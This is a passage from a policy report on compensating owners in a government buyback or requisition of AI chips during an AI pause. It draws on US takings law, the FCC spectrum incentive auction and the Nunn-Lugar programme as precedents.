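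No comparable ban applies to today's AI chips, so the government could not rely on *McCutchen* if it outlawed them tomorrow. It might be able to do so for chips sold later. If Congress made every new AI chip subject to surrender during a declared pause, buyers' property rights would include that limit from the start. Three fifths of the present stock is less than a year old, so at that pace such a law could cover most American computing power within a year or two. Owners would argue, citing *Horne*, that Congress cannot make people give up compensation as a condition of taking part in ordinary trade, and it is hard to say who would win.

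The Supreme Court invalidated the bump-stock rule in 2024, holding that bump stocks are not machine guns, and owners who had obeyed the rule revived their claims. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims let the manufacturer Slide Fire seek payment for about 85,000 destroyed devices, rejecting the government's argument that an order to destroy or surrender property is not a physical taking. Because the order had been unlawful, the court also let Slide Fire seek the cost of the destruction. Slide Fire can also seek compensation for ten patents that the rule allegedly made useless, an argument that chip designers such as Nvidia could try if a pause also closed the factories. In *Lane v. United States*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas likewise let a takings claim over bump stocks proceed. These rulings establish only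 that the claims can go ahead.

The government's other defence would be the police power, under which a state may condemn contraband or noxious goods without paying. The trial court relied on this doctrine in the first bump-stock cases, but the Federal Circuit upheld the result on different grounds, so the doctrine's reach is uncertain. It fits chips poorly, since they are lawful goods and most proposals for a pause would keep many of them running. In 1986 Congress exempted machine guns that people already lawfully owned, partly to avoid a large compensation bill, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. A pause could not include a similar exemption, because it has to cover existing chips.

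Courts would also take far too long to settle the price before a pause had to begin. The MIRI draft gives states 120 days to gather their chips into declared facilities, whereas Slide Fire destroyed its stock in early 2019 and was still arguing in mid-2026 about whether it had a valid claim. A requisition law can require owners to hand over their property before the price is settled. Under American shipping law in the Second World War, an owner could accept 75 percent of the government's offer at once and sue for the rest.

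### Value created by the government's own demand

A dispute over a steam tug owned by a man named Cors led to a ruling that would matter in any large buyback. Cors bought the tug, built in 1895, from the Coast Guard for $2,875 in March 1942 and spent about $5,700 on repairs. The War Shipping Administration requisitioned it that October and offered him $9,000, but he wanted $20,000. A lower court awarded him the market price of $15,500 and found that wartime conditions accounted for $5,000 of it.

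The government's own requisitions had helped cause that increase. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government need not pay for value that its own demand had created, which the Court called "hold-up value". Cors could still be paid for any increase that came from his repairs or from a general rise in prices. The lower court had not worked out how much came from each cause, so the Supreme Court reversed the award.

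A chip buyback could easily push up prices in the same way. The replacement price estimated above is $17,200 per H100-equivalent. If the market price rose to $22,000 after early purchases, later sellers could not claim whatever part of the $4,800 increase the programme had caused. Speculators who bought chips hoping for generous compensation would have no right to profit from the taking. But officials would have to show how much of the increase came from their own buying, which would be difficult in a market where AI companies were already competing for scarce chips.

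### Bans that leave chips with their owners

A government might instead ban training, or all use of AI chips, and leave the hardware where it is. Courts then ask whether the regulation amounts to a taking. The test comes from *Penn Central* (1978), a dispute over New York's refusal to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Judges weigh the economic impact on the owner, how much the regulation interferes with the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

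Suppose a training ban reduces the value of an H100-equivalent from $17,200 to $9,200. The owner loses 47 percent but can still rent the chip out for inference, and American courts have rarely found a taking where an owner kept half the value. The ban would apply to every owner and serve public safety, both of which also favour the government. The owner's best argument would be that the chips were lawful when bought and that the owner expected to use them for training, one of their main purposes. That argument is weaker for chips than for land, because the Supreme Court warned in an earlier case quoted in *Horne* that owners of movable goods should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless.

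Owners might also claim compensation for government cameras or monitoring devices fixed permanently inside a data centre. They could cite the Supreme Court's ruling that a law requiring a landlord to accept a cable company's box on the roof is a physical taking, however slight the harm. The sums would probably be trivial compared with the value of the chips.

A government can therefore often remove much of a chip's value without paying, but it owes compensation if it takes the chip. This gives it an incentive to ban training first and buy the chips afterwards at the lower price.

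### The earlier value or the later one

Whether the government could save money this way depends on why the price had fallen. For example, a chip might have a market value of $17,200 per H100-equivalent before anyone expects a pause. The government then announces a ban on training and, some months later, a compulsory purchase. By the day of the handover, the price has fallen to $6,000. In this example, $1,000 of the $11,200 fall comes from ordinary ageing, $8,000 from the ban, and $2,200 from buyers' reluctance to pay for something the government is about to take.

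The owner should not bear the last $2,200. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co* (1961), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a power company owned the right to flood a stretch of farmland, and the government took that right for its own reservoir. The right was worth more if the company was more likely to use it. The Court told the lower court to ignore the prospect of the taking when estimating that likelihood. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1970), the Court stated the general principle that compensation should neither rise nor fall because of the public project that makes the taking necessary. *Cors* concerned a rise in value, but the principle also covers a fall.

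The $8,000 is harder to settle. Courts normally value property subject to the lawful restrictions on it, so land that can only be farmed is priced as farmland, not as a possible housing estate. But they disregard a restriction that was a step towards the taking, because otherwise a government could lower the price by regulating the property before buying it. The answer therefore depends on whether the training ban and the purchase are separate measures or parts of one project.

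| Rule for the price | Per H100-equivalent | Cluster of 1,000 | 5% of the world stock | Whole world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price on the day of handover | $6,000 | $6.0 million | $15 billion | $300 billion |
| Ignore the expected purchase, count the ban | $8,200 | $8.2 million | $20.5 billion | $410 billion |
| Ignore both the expected purchase and the ban | $16,200 | $16.2 million | $40.5 billion | $810 billion |

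*Own arithmetic from the assumed price falls above, for a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents.*

American law seems to rule out a price of $6,000. The government's case for paying $8,200 rather than $16,200 would be strongest if it bought only small clusters. The ban would then also apply to the 95 percent of computing power that stayed in private hands, so it would clearly have a purpose separate from the buyback. If the government bought everything, owners could argue that the ban had no separate purpose, because no private chips would remain for it to restrict. A complete buyback could therefore cost more per chip as well as in total.

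The price could also depend on when the project is considered to have begun. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), a case about land for a relocated railway, the U.S. Supreme Court excluded value that arose after the government had committed itself to the project. A year of rumours and negotiations might precede the government's commitment to a pause, and owners could bear the losses from that period.

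Congress could settle much of this by writing a reference date into the law. South Carolina did this in 1779, when it let officials seize necessary goods for public use and pay what similar goods had sold for on 9 October 1778. A chip law could use average prices in the three months before negotiations became public, less a fixed deduction for age. On a five-year depreciation schedule, the deduction would be $3,440 a year (own arithmetic). Congress may pay more than the constitutional minimum but not less, so a court could still increase an award based on too low a figure.

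### The Defense Production Act

The president already has some power to buy chips under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law for securing supplies needed for national defence. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) argues that GPUs qualify and that the government could use the act to build a public computing service. Title III of the act allows purchases for government use or resale. The president must first declare that the item is essential to national defence, that the market would not otherwise supply enough of it, and that a purchase is the most practical remedy. Purchases above $50 million also need approval from Congress. The act lets presidents waive these conditions in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortfall, and they often do.

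The Defense Production Act is poorly suited to a buyback. Title III is for creating, maintaining or expanding industrial capacity, whereas a buyback would take capacity out of use. A president might argue that government-owned chips still count as protected capacity, which would be more plausible if the chips kept running than if officials destroyed them. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, so it could claim new chips from Nvidia, but not chips that Microsoft or a university already owns. The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

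The fund that pays for purchases is too small in any case. It can hold at most $750 million, excluding the current year's appropriations. At $17,200 per H100-equivalent, that would buy about 44,000, roughly what chip makers sell in nine hours at the late-2026 rate (own arithmetic). A buyback of any significant size would need a new law and a new appropriation.

### Foreign owners and investment treaties

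A foreign company with chips in the United States can usually rely on the Fifth Amendment for compensation if the government takes them. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1931 in a case about ship contracts that the government had seized from a Russian company. A foreign company may also have rights under an investment treaty, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors and usually let them take disputes to international arbitrators.

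The United States' 2012 model investment treaty is typical. It allows a state to expropriate an investment only for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process and for prompt payment. The price is the fair market value immediately before the expropriation, ignoring any change caused by the plan becoming known earlier. This gives foreign owners the same protection against an announcement effect that American courts give. The treaty does not clearly protect them against a genuine ban on training, because under its terms non-discriminatory regulation for public welfare rarely counts as expropriation. A state could not safely pay its own companies the earlier value and foreign companies the later value.

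Investment treaties cover only some foreign owners, and many contain exceptions for security. The United States and China have no such treaty in force with each other. American cloud companies with data centres abroad would depend on the host country's law and any treaty it had signed. Governments that negotiated a pause could avoid years of arbitration by agreeing on a common valuation date and price formula in the pause treaty.

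### Paying per chip or per unit of capacity

A posted price list suits small clusters, because there are too many of them to value individually. The government announces its prices and anyone may sell at them, so an owner such as a university knows immediately what it would get. But everyone gets the same price, so owners who would have sold for less receive a windfall, and those who value their chips more keep them.

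The unit of payment determines which chips owners sell. The table compares a flat payment of $20,000 per chip with one of $17,200 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's A100 preceded the H100, and its H20 has reduced computing speed and was made for the Chinese market.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Assumed resale value | Response to $20,000 per chip | Cost per H100-equivalent at the flat price | Offer at $17,200 per H100-equivalent | Response |
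|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | $5,000 | sell | $62,500 | $5,500 | sell |
| H20 | 0.15 | $12,000 | sell | $133,000 | $2,600 | keep |
| H100 | 1 | $15,000 | sell | $20,000 | $17,200 | sell |
| GB300 | 2.5 | $43,000 | keep | none sold | $43,000 | undecided |

*Own arithmetic; the resale values are illustrative.*

The flat price would attract the oldest and weakest hardware. If A100 owners sold first, $1 billion would remove only 16,000 H100-equivalents, and none of the most powerful chips. The capacity price would remove 58,000 H100-equivalents for the same money. It would also make GB300 owners consider selling, though they might need a small premium to agree.

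But a price list based on operations alone would offer so little for the H20 that no sensible owner would sell, because the chip's value lies in its memory, which is 20 percent larger than an H100's. The MIRI draft deals with a similar problem by covering any cluster whose computing capacity or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. A price list could likewise base each chip's price on the higher of its computing and memory ratings. The owner of an H20 would then receive about $20,600.

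Any price list would also need rules about the chips' condition. A flat price would bring in dead chips from repair shops. The lower price for broken chips in the MIRI draft would discourage this. A cut-off date for purchases would stop dealers from importing old chips to sell to the government. Larger payments for undeclared chips raise separate incentive problems.

### The FCC's auction of television frequencies

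An auction lets the government discover what price owners would accept. The closest model is the incentive auction that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American broadcasting and telecoms regulator, ran in 2016 and 2017 to buy frequencies from television stations and sell them to mobile phone companies.

The FCC began by choosing how much of the television band to clear. It then offered each station an opening price to go off the air, higher for stations that reached more people and blocked more neighbouring channels. The highest opening price was $900 million. Stations could accept a lower price to move to a less desirable part of the band, and those that gave up their channel could arrange to share another station's.

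In each round the FCC lowered its offers. A station could stay in at the lower price or drop out and remain on the air. Software checked whether each station still in the bidding could fit into the smaller television band alongside those that had dropped out. Once a station no longer fitted, the FCC had to buy it, so its price stopped falling and it became a provisional winner.

The mobile companies then bid for the cleared frequencies in an ordinary ascending auction. Three times they offered too little to pay the stations and cover costs, so the FCC reduced its target and resumed both auctions.

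| Stage | Frequencies to clear | Stations' total price | Mobile companies' bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.05 billion | $19.8 billion |

The 175 stations received $10.05 billion, an average of $57 million each. The FCC moved nearly a thousand others to new channels and reimbursed their costs from a special fund.

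The FCC's first target was 50 percent larger than its last but would have cost more than eight times as much. Once the FCC needed nearly every station in a crowded city, the remaining ones could stop bidding while the price was still very high. A chip buyback that aimed to remove almost everything would face the same steep rise in price. It would also have no equivalent of the mobile companies, because nobody would pay for computing power that a government had retired. Taxpayers would have to cover the whole cost, unless the pause only capped AI use and officials could sell permits to operate the remaining chips.

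### Holding out and bidding together

Chip ownership is far more concentrated than television was. If the five largest American owners still hold 71 percent of the stock, everyone else has about 14.5 million of the 50 million H100-equivalents. An auction to remove 20 million could not succeed without chips from at least one of the five. If the target were 40 million, Google could block the auction alone and demand almost any price, because all other owners together would have only 37.5 million (own arithmetic).

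Even a less dominant owner can gain by holding some chips back. Suppose a government wants 10,000 chips and pays every winner the same price. Small owners would sell 6,000 at $15,000 each and another 4,000 at $25,000. One large owner has 5,000 and would also accept $15,000. If it offers them all, the auction ends at $15,000 and the government pays $150 million. If it offers only 3,000, only 9,000 chips are available at that price, so the auction ends at $25,000 and the government pays $250 million. The large owner earns an extra $30 million on the 3,000 chips it sells and keeps the other 2,000.

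The FCC faced this danger too. Investment firms had bought dozens of stations before the auction, and the economists Ulrich Doraszelski, Katja Seim and their colleagues argued that owners of several stations could profit by withdrawing some to raise the price of the rest. The FCC barred participants from telling one another about their bids. This rule would be harder to enforce among five companies that already know each other's capacity and plans well, and they could keep prices high without communicating.

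A credible power of compulsory purchase would weaken both tactics. If owners knew that a court would set the price of any chips they didn't sell, none could expect to get much more than market value by waiting. The auction would then work best for the hundreds or thousands of medium-sized owners, because the government needs many of their chips but no particular owner's. For the largest companies, it seems more realistic to negotiate a price, with a court setting it if talks fail.

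### Leased chips, pledged chips and chips on order

The company that runs a chip often does not own it outright, so the government has to know whom to pay. Possessing property is not enough to claim payment for it. At the time of the bump-stock ban, a dealer held 73,000 of Slide Fire's devices and was selling them on its behalf. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims ruled in March 2026 that Slide Fire still owned them, so Slide Fire, not the dealer, had the claim for their value.

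When several parties have rights in the same property, a court can value the whole property first and then divide that sum among them, an approach the U.S. Supreme Court approved in the case of the flooded farmland. For example, a chip might be worth $17,200 and have two years left on a lease at $12,000 a year, when the market rent is $14,000. The tenant would lose a saving of $2,000 a year, which has a present value of about $3,500 at a discount rate of 10 percent. The tenant would get that amount, and the owner would get the remaining $13,700 (own arithmetic). If the lease were at the market rent, the tenant would get nothing for it.

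Many AI developers are in a weaker position than this tenant because they buy computing time as a service and have no right to particular machines. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel cheaply, and the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but not taken it, so the buyer received no compensation. If their cloud companies could no longer deliver, OpenAI and Anthropic might have to rely on whatever their contracts promise.

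The result can differ if the government takes over a buyer's contract. During the First World War, a federal shipping agency took over a customer's order for an unfinished ship and got the ship at the old, lower price. The U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1924 that the customer should receive the value of its rights under the contract, regardless of how much it had paid so far. If the government took delivery in place of a company that had ordered GB300s at $43,000 each, and the market price was then $50,000, the company could claim the $7,000 difference on each one plus its deposit. If the government closed the factory instead, the company's position would be closer to that of the disappointed steel buyer.

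Lenders have stronger rights. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), suppliers held liens (legal claims for unpaid bills) on boats under construction for the Navy. The government took the boats and made the liens unenforceable, and the Supreme Court held that the government owed the suppliers compensation. A buyback would normally pay the lender first and give the owner what was left. If the loan is $15,000 per H100-equivalent, a price of $16,200 repays the lender and leaves the owner $1,200, while a price of $8,200 goes entirely to the lender and leaves $6,800 of the loan unpaid. Whether a heavily indebted cloud company survived could therefore depend on the valuation date. American lenders usually record their liens in public registers, which officials could check before paying.

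Storing chips for a few years during a pause and then returning them would be a temporary taking. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the Army had occupied a warehouse for part of the company's long lease. The U.S. Supreme Court based compensation on the market rent for such short-term use and allowed for the cost of moving out. Three years' rent for chips could come close to their purchase price because their remaining useful life is so short.

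### Whether compensation would be a bailout

At replacement prices, the five largest owners would receive about $610 billion for the whole stock (own arithmetic). Payment on this scale would invite the charge that the public was rescuing AI companies from their own risky investments. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, a statement from a research group critical of the industry, argues that the US government has already begun to bail the industry out, citing tax subsidies for data centres, direct investments in AI companies, and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that would power Microsoft's data centres. The statement does not discuss buybacks, but it defines a bailout as support that prevents the collapse of a company or industry, which is a useful test of whether a buyback would be one.

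Compensation for a compulsory purchase does not meet that definition if courts set it properly. The owner gives up an asset and receives its value, and has the same right to payment whether the company is thriving or failing. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated in 1961 that an owner "must be made whole but is not entitled to more". It also approved a passage that gives the test as "What has the owner lost? not, What has the taker gained?" Under that test, an AI company could not charge the government for the value of avoiding a catastrophe. If chip prices had already dropped because demand for AI was disappointing, the owners would bear that loss.

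The legal reply does not cover a voluntary purchase at a generous price, because the Constitution does not oblige a government to buy. If the government offered $17,200 for chips whose market value was $8,000 for reasons unrelated to the pause, the extra $9,200 would be a rescue in the ordinary sense of the word.

Supporters of payment could answer that a pause needs the owners' cooperation. A company that expects fair compensation has less reason to hide chips, move them abroad or fight the programme in court for years. Officials would also need its inventory records and help from its engineers. As the MIRI ratings suggest, this argument is convincing for small owners but weaker for Google or Microsoft, because a government could secure their compliance through inspection and the threat of penalties. However, a handful of very rich companies might be able to stop the law from passing by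 lobbying against it, and compensation could be necessary to win their acceptance.

Generous terms also encourage more building before any pause begins. If an investor sees a 20 percent chance that a pause will make a new chip worthless, the expected loss without compensation is $3,440 per H100-equivalent at current prices, which discourages some building. A promise of full payment removes this deterrent, so the government would face a larger stock and a larger bill. It could limit this effect by announcing early that any voluntary programme would exclude chips bought after a certain date. In a compulsory purchase, however, the owners of those later chips would probably still have a constitutional right to their market value.

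## Paying another state to dismantle its arsenal: Nunn-Lugar

A government that wants another state to give up its AI chips has to negotiate, because it cannot seize them or ask a court to set the price. The largest precedent for paying foreign governments to give up dangerous hardware is Cooperative Threat Reduction, an American programme that helped former Soviet states secure and destroy nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Most people call it Nunn-Lugar, after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who proposed it. Between 1992 and 2013 it helped take more than 7,600 nuclear warheads out of service. AI chips differ from most of the weapons the programme dealt with in that they earn their owners money rather than costing them money.

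### The law and its conditions

A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 raised fears that the Soviet Union would lose control of its nuclear weapons as it broke up. Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev asked Western countries for help in dismantling them. That November, Congress passed the *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991*, which let the U.S. president transfer up to $400 million from the existing defence budget. The money could pay for destroying weapons, moving and guarding them beforehand, and setting up safeguards against their spread. The act called for American technology and technicians wherever feasible, so much of the help came as equipment and services rather than cash.

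The president first had to certify to Congress that a recipient was committed to six things:

- spending substantial resources of its own on dismantling weapons
- forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the weapons it destroyed
- not reusing nuclear material or other components in new nuclear weapons
- helping the United States verify the destruction
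- complying with arms control agreements
- respecting human rights, including those of minorities

The president also had to give Congress 15 days' notice before committing money to a project. The act provided for recipients to repay the aid in oil or other raw materials if the president thought it appropriate.

In June 1992 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed an umbrella agreement that gave the programme its legal basis in Russia. The Pentagon then negotiated narrower agreements with Russian agencies for each type of work. Money was not the main constraint at first. *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that officials had yet to assign most of the $400 million to specific projects.

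### A plant for fuel that Russia had already used

One of the programme's worst failures is also one of its best-documented projects, because the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General examined it in *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002). Russia had asked for help disposing of 30,000 tonnes of heptyl, a liquid missile fuel, and 123,000 tonnes of the oxidisers that make such fuel burn. It needed somewhere to put these liquids before it could scrap the missiles.

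The Pentagon included the project in an agreement it signed with a Russian government committee in August 1993. It first offered incinerators, but the two sides later chose a plant that would convert the heptyl into commercial products. In April 1995 the Pentagon hired the American company Thiokol to build the plant at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Pentagon also supplied 125 railcars, 670 tank containers and seven cranes to move and store the fuel. American officials paid the contractors directly, which made it harder for anyone in Russia to divert the money.

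The agreement allowed the Pentagon to audit its equipment up to three times a year, with 30 days' written notice and at no more than two sites at once. In 1998 and 1999, inspectors compared the containers' serial numbers with a list and noted their condition. They had neither the equipment nor the training to check the contents safely, so they relied on what Russian officials told them. They also had no right to see railway records or to enter the tank farms where the Russian defence ministry kept the fuel. The audits stopped after June 1999 because the two governments had not agreed on new procedures.

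In early 2002, with the plant almost complete, Russian space officials admitted that most of the fuel was gone. Russia had stopped making heptyl in the mid-1990s, and the defence ministry had been selling missile fuel for space launches. Between 1995 and June 2002, Russia launched 102 heptyl-fuelled rockets, which used more than 12,500 tonnes. Engine tests could have raised the total above 25,000 tonnes.

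The United States had spent $95.5 million on the plant and on designs for a second one to process oxidiser, and at least another $41.7 million on moving and storing the liquids. Guarding and maintaining the unused plant cost more than $197,000 a month, and officials thought its most valuable parts might sell for $3 million.

The agreement did not oblige Russia to deliver any fuel and set no penalty for failing to do so. The Russian agency in charge of the project did not control the fuel, and its project manager said he had learned of the sales only in December 2001. The Pentagon had some warning, because Russian officials had said in 1992 that they would use about 3,000 tonnes for launches, but the project's risk assessments never mentioned other uses. The fuel was a disposal problem when the two sides made the agreement, but it became valuable while the Americans were building the plant.

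### Paying after the work is done

A US-funded project to build a plant in Russia for burning solid rocket fuel failed before construction of the main facility began. In 1997 the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin a $52.4 million contract for the plant, which was meant to burn 17,494 tonnes of propellant. Pentagon reviewers warned that year that Russian environmental permits could take much longer than the contractor expected. The project moved from Perm to Votkinsk because of environmental concerns, but met local opposition again. In January 2003 Russia announced that it could not provide the land. The United States had spent $99.7 million by then, according to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Solid Rocket Motor Disposition Facility Project* (2003).

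The Pentagon then changed the terms. Russia would burn the propellant itself, and the United States would reimburse it only after the work was done. Arms control rules already specified what counted as destroying this type of missile, such as crushing the empty motor cases, cutting them in two or blowing them up.

Reimbursement only works if the recipient can pay for the work first. Russia probably could in 2003, but in 1994 its atomic energy ministry could not afford to start a much smaller job without an American advance.

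### What the programme spent and eliminated

Congress appropriated $5.1 billion for the programme for fiscal years 1992 to 2003, so the two failed plants account for about 4 percent of the money (own arithmetic). *Former Soviet Union Threat Reduction*, a Pentagon budget document, gives annual totals of $400 million to $451 million for the early 2000s. The administration requested $519 million for 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. If budgets in the intervening years stayed roughly within that range, the total through 2013 was $9 billion to $10 billion (own arithmetic). That total includes chemical and biological work and, in later years, projects outside the former Soviet Union.

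The table gives the main nuclear results from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013).

| Item | Number around 1994 | Eliminated by 31 May 2013 | Share eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 57% |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 63% |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 60% |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 45% |
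| Strategic bombers | 233 | 155 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 74% |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 69% |

*Shares are own arithmetic.*

These figures overstate what the payments achieved. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, already required deep cuts, so some of these weapons would have been eliminated even without American money. The first line also counts warheads taken out of service, whether or not they were dismantled. The programme's clearest success is that Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all their nuclear weapons.

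Most of the work in Russia ended when the umbrella agreement expired in June 2013. *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015), by the Congressional Research Service, explains that Russia could by then afford many of the projects itself. Russian officials also seemed unwilling to let American contractors into sensitive military sites, even if refusing meant losing the money. A narrower agreement kept some nuclear security work going, but in late 2014 Russia stopped accepting American help to protect its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

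### What Ukraine wanted for its warheads

After the Soviet collapse, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles, 44 strategic bombers and about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011), a history by a former US ambassador to Kyiv, lists four things the Ukrainian government wanted before it would give them up: guarantees of Ukraine's sovereignty and borders, payment for the highly enriched uranium (HEU) in the warheads, outside funding to destroy the missiles, silos and bombers, and a say in how and where the weapons would be eliminated. HEU is uranium in which the isotope U-235 makes up at least 20 percent, and it can be used in weapons if that share is high enough.

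The arsenal was less useful to Ukraine than its size suggests. Soon after independence, senior missile officers and government officials spent a day reviewing whether the country could run its own nuclear force. Ukraine had no nuclear test site, and many of its missiles and warheads would reach the end of their service lives by the late 1990s. Replacing the Soviet support system would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. According to both governments, launching a missile required orders from Moscow as well as Kyiv. Pifer suggests that Ukrainian officials kept quiet about the review to protect their bargaining position.

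Ukraine and Russia also disagreed about who owned the warheads. Many Ukrainian legislators believed Ukraine had inherited them. Russia rejected this, partly because a state that owned nuclear weapons could not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state. American officials mostly avoided the question, but they accepted that Ukraine had a right to the economic value of the uranium. This allowed the parties to agree on payment without first settling ownership.

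Ukraine and Russia announced their own deal in September 1993, but it collapsed almost immediately, and Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, faced criticism at home for giving up too much for too little. The United States then joined the talks directly. It had already relaxed its conditions for aid in June 1993. Until then it had insisted that Ukraine's parliament first approve the relevant treaties, but now it was ready to start paying once Ukraine began removing warheads from its missiles.

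### Reactor fuel for warheads

On 14 January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement, under which Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would supply Ukraine's nuclear power stations with fuel made from low-enriched uranium (LEU), which contains less than 20 percent U-235. The amount would match the HEU in the warheads, less the cost of processing. The United States promised at least $175 million from Nunn-Lugar to help destroy missiles, silos and bombers.

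Ukraine would ship warheads while Russia shipped fuel, so neither side had to hand over everything before receiving anything. In the first ten months Ukraine would deliver at least 200 warheads and Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium (LEU), or up to half a tonne per warhead. Russia's atomic energy ministry lacked the money to begin, so Washington gave it a $60 million advance on the Russian uranium that the US planned to buy.

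The presidents put two politically awkward promises in private letters. Kravchuk promised that all warheads would leave Ukraine by 1 June 1996, a date he did not want to defend in parliament. Yeltsin promised compensation for the uranium in the short-range warheads that Ukraine had sent to Russia in 1992. Moscow feared that other former Soviet republics would demand the same if they found out. The two countries later agreed that Russia would write off $400 million to $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt. American officials doubted that Ukraine could ever have repaid this debt, so the write-off may have cost Russia little.

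The first 60 warheads left Ukraine in March 1994, and Ukraine reported in April that fuel had begun to arrive. Russia let Ukrainian experts monitor the dismantling, a step its military considered nearly unprecedented. In May 1996 a dispute over the debt write-off threatened to stop the last shipments, but the two governments resolved it. The last two trains left on 31 May, a day before the deadline, and Ukraine destroyed its last missile silo in 2001.

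In the late 1990s Russia acquired some of Ukraine's missiles and strategic bombers, usually in exchange for debt relief. Ukraine counted them as eliminated, although they had only moved to Russia's arsenal.

### The security assurances and Russia's invasions

Ukraine received its security assurances in the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek action by the UN Security Council if another state attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but only to consult in other disputes.

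American officials had deliberately kept these commitments weak. They wanted to avoid a treaty that would need the Senate's approval, and they offered "assurances" because "guarantees" might imply the kind of protection NATO members had. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, so the American delegation read a statement into the negotiating record specifying which meaning applied.

Pifer called the trilateral process a diplomatic success before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The invasions made many Ukrainians see the process as a mistake. Five days before the 2022 invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky warned that Ukraine might question the 1994 decisions if new consultations brought no security guarantees. Clinton said in 2023 that he felt a personal stake in the war because he had persuaded Ukraine to give up its weapons.

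Nobody can know whether a Ukrainian nuclear force would have deterred Russia. Ukraine would have had to pay for it during an economic collapse, find a way to control it without Moscow, and accept a serious rift with the United States and Europe. The staged exchanges in the bargain worked, but Russia broke the part that depended on a lasting promise after Ukraine had nothing left to withhold.

### Whether the aid paid for new weapons

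Critics of Nunn-Lugar argued that it freed Russian money for rearmament. If Russia would have scrapped a submarine anyway, an American offer to do the job lets Russia spend the savings on something else, perhaps a new submarine. Paying in kind does not prevent this. The sum that becomes available is

money freed = value of the aid × share of the work Russia would have paid for itself

The aid freed Russian money for other uses only to the extent that Russia would have done the work without it. If Russia would have done a quarter of the work, $400 million of aid freed $100 million.

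The critics' case is stronger because START I required Russia to destroy many of these weapons. Russia also brought a new land-based missile, the Topol-M, into service in the late 1990s while it was receiving American help to destroy older ones. The law's safeguard against excessive modernisation was weak, since it required only a commitment to avoid it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the president's power to waive the certification requirements also became a subject of debate.

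Supporters could reply that Russia was too poor in the 1990s to do the work quickly, if at all. The $60 million advance is good evidence of this, at least for that project. They could also argue that the United States benefited from the destruction even if Russia saved some money. William Perry, defence secretary under Clinton, called the programme "defense by other means".

The reply is persuasive for the early years, when aid probably changed a good deal and so freed relatively little Russian money for other uses. It is weaker for the years just before 2013, when Russia could pay for many of the projects itself. The rocket fuel case is worse still, because Russia earned money from goods that the United States was paying to destroy. The Pentagon's auditors recommended asking Russia to spend the proceeds on dismantling weapons, and the Pentagon secured the right to audit those proceeds.

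### Why chips would cost more to give up

An owner will accept an offer if

payment ≥ value of keeping the item + cost of disposing of it

An ageing missile can have a negative value, because it needs guards and maintenance and eventually becomes dangerous. Its owner may agree to give it up even if the offer covers only part of the disposal cost. A working AI chip, by contrast, has future earnings worth about $21,800 per H100-equivalent, on the assumptions used earlier.

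At that price, the original $400 million would buy about 18,000 H100-equivalents. The $5.1 billion that Congress appropriated for 1992 to 2003 would buy 234,000, or half a percent of the world's stock (own arithmetic). Adjusting for inflation would roughly double these numbers, bringing the larger one to only about 1 percent of the stock.

A purchase from China would be far larger than anything Nunn-Lugar attempted. If China still has about 10 percent of the world's computing capacity, that is 5 million H100-equivalents, worth about $110 billion (own arithmetic). The Chinese government might demand more, since the chips may have military or strategic value to it that rents do not reflect. Congress would be very unlikely to pay the United States' main rival that much. It seems more realistic for the two countries to reduce their stocks together, each compensating its own companies, and for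 international payments to go to poorer countries with fewer chips.

Russia's financial weakness also gave the United States influence that it would not have over China. Once Russia could afford to refuse the aid, it closed its military sites to American contractors. A chip agreement should therefore not rely on aid alone to secure inspections, because a state could end them by declining the money. A separate treaty can keep them going. After the umbrella agreement expired, the United States continued for several years to monitor Russia's deployed nuclear forces under New START, a separate arms reduction treaty.

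### What a chip programme could copy

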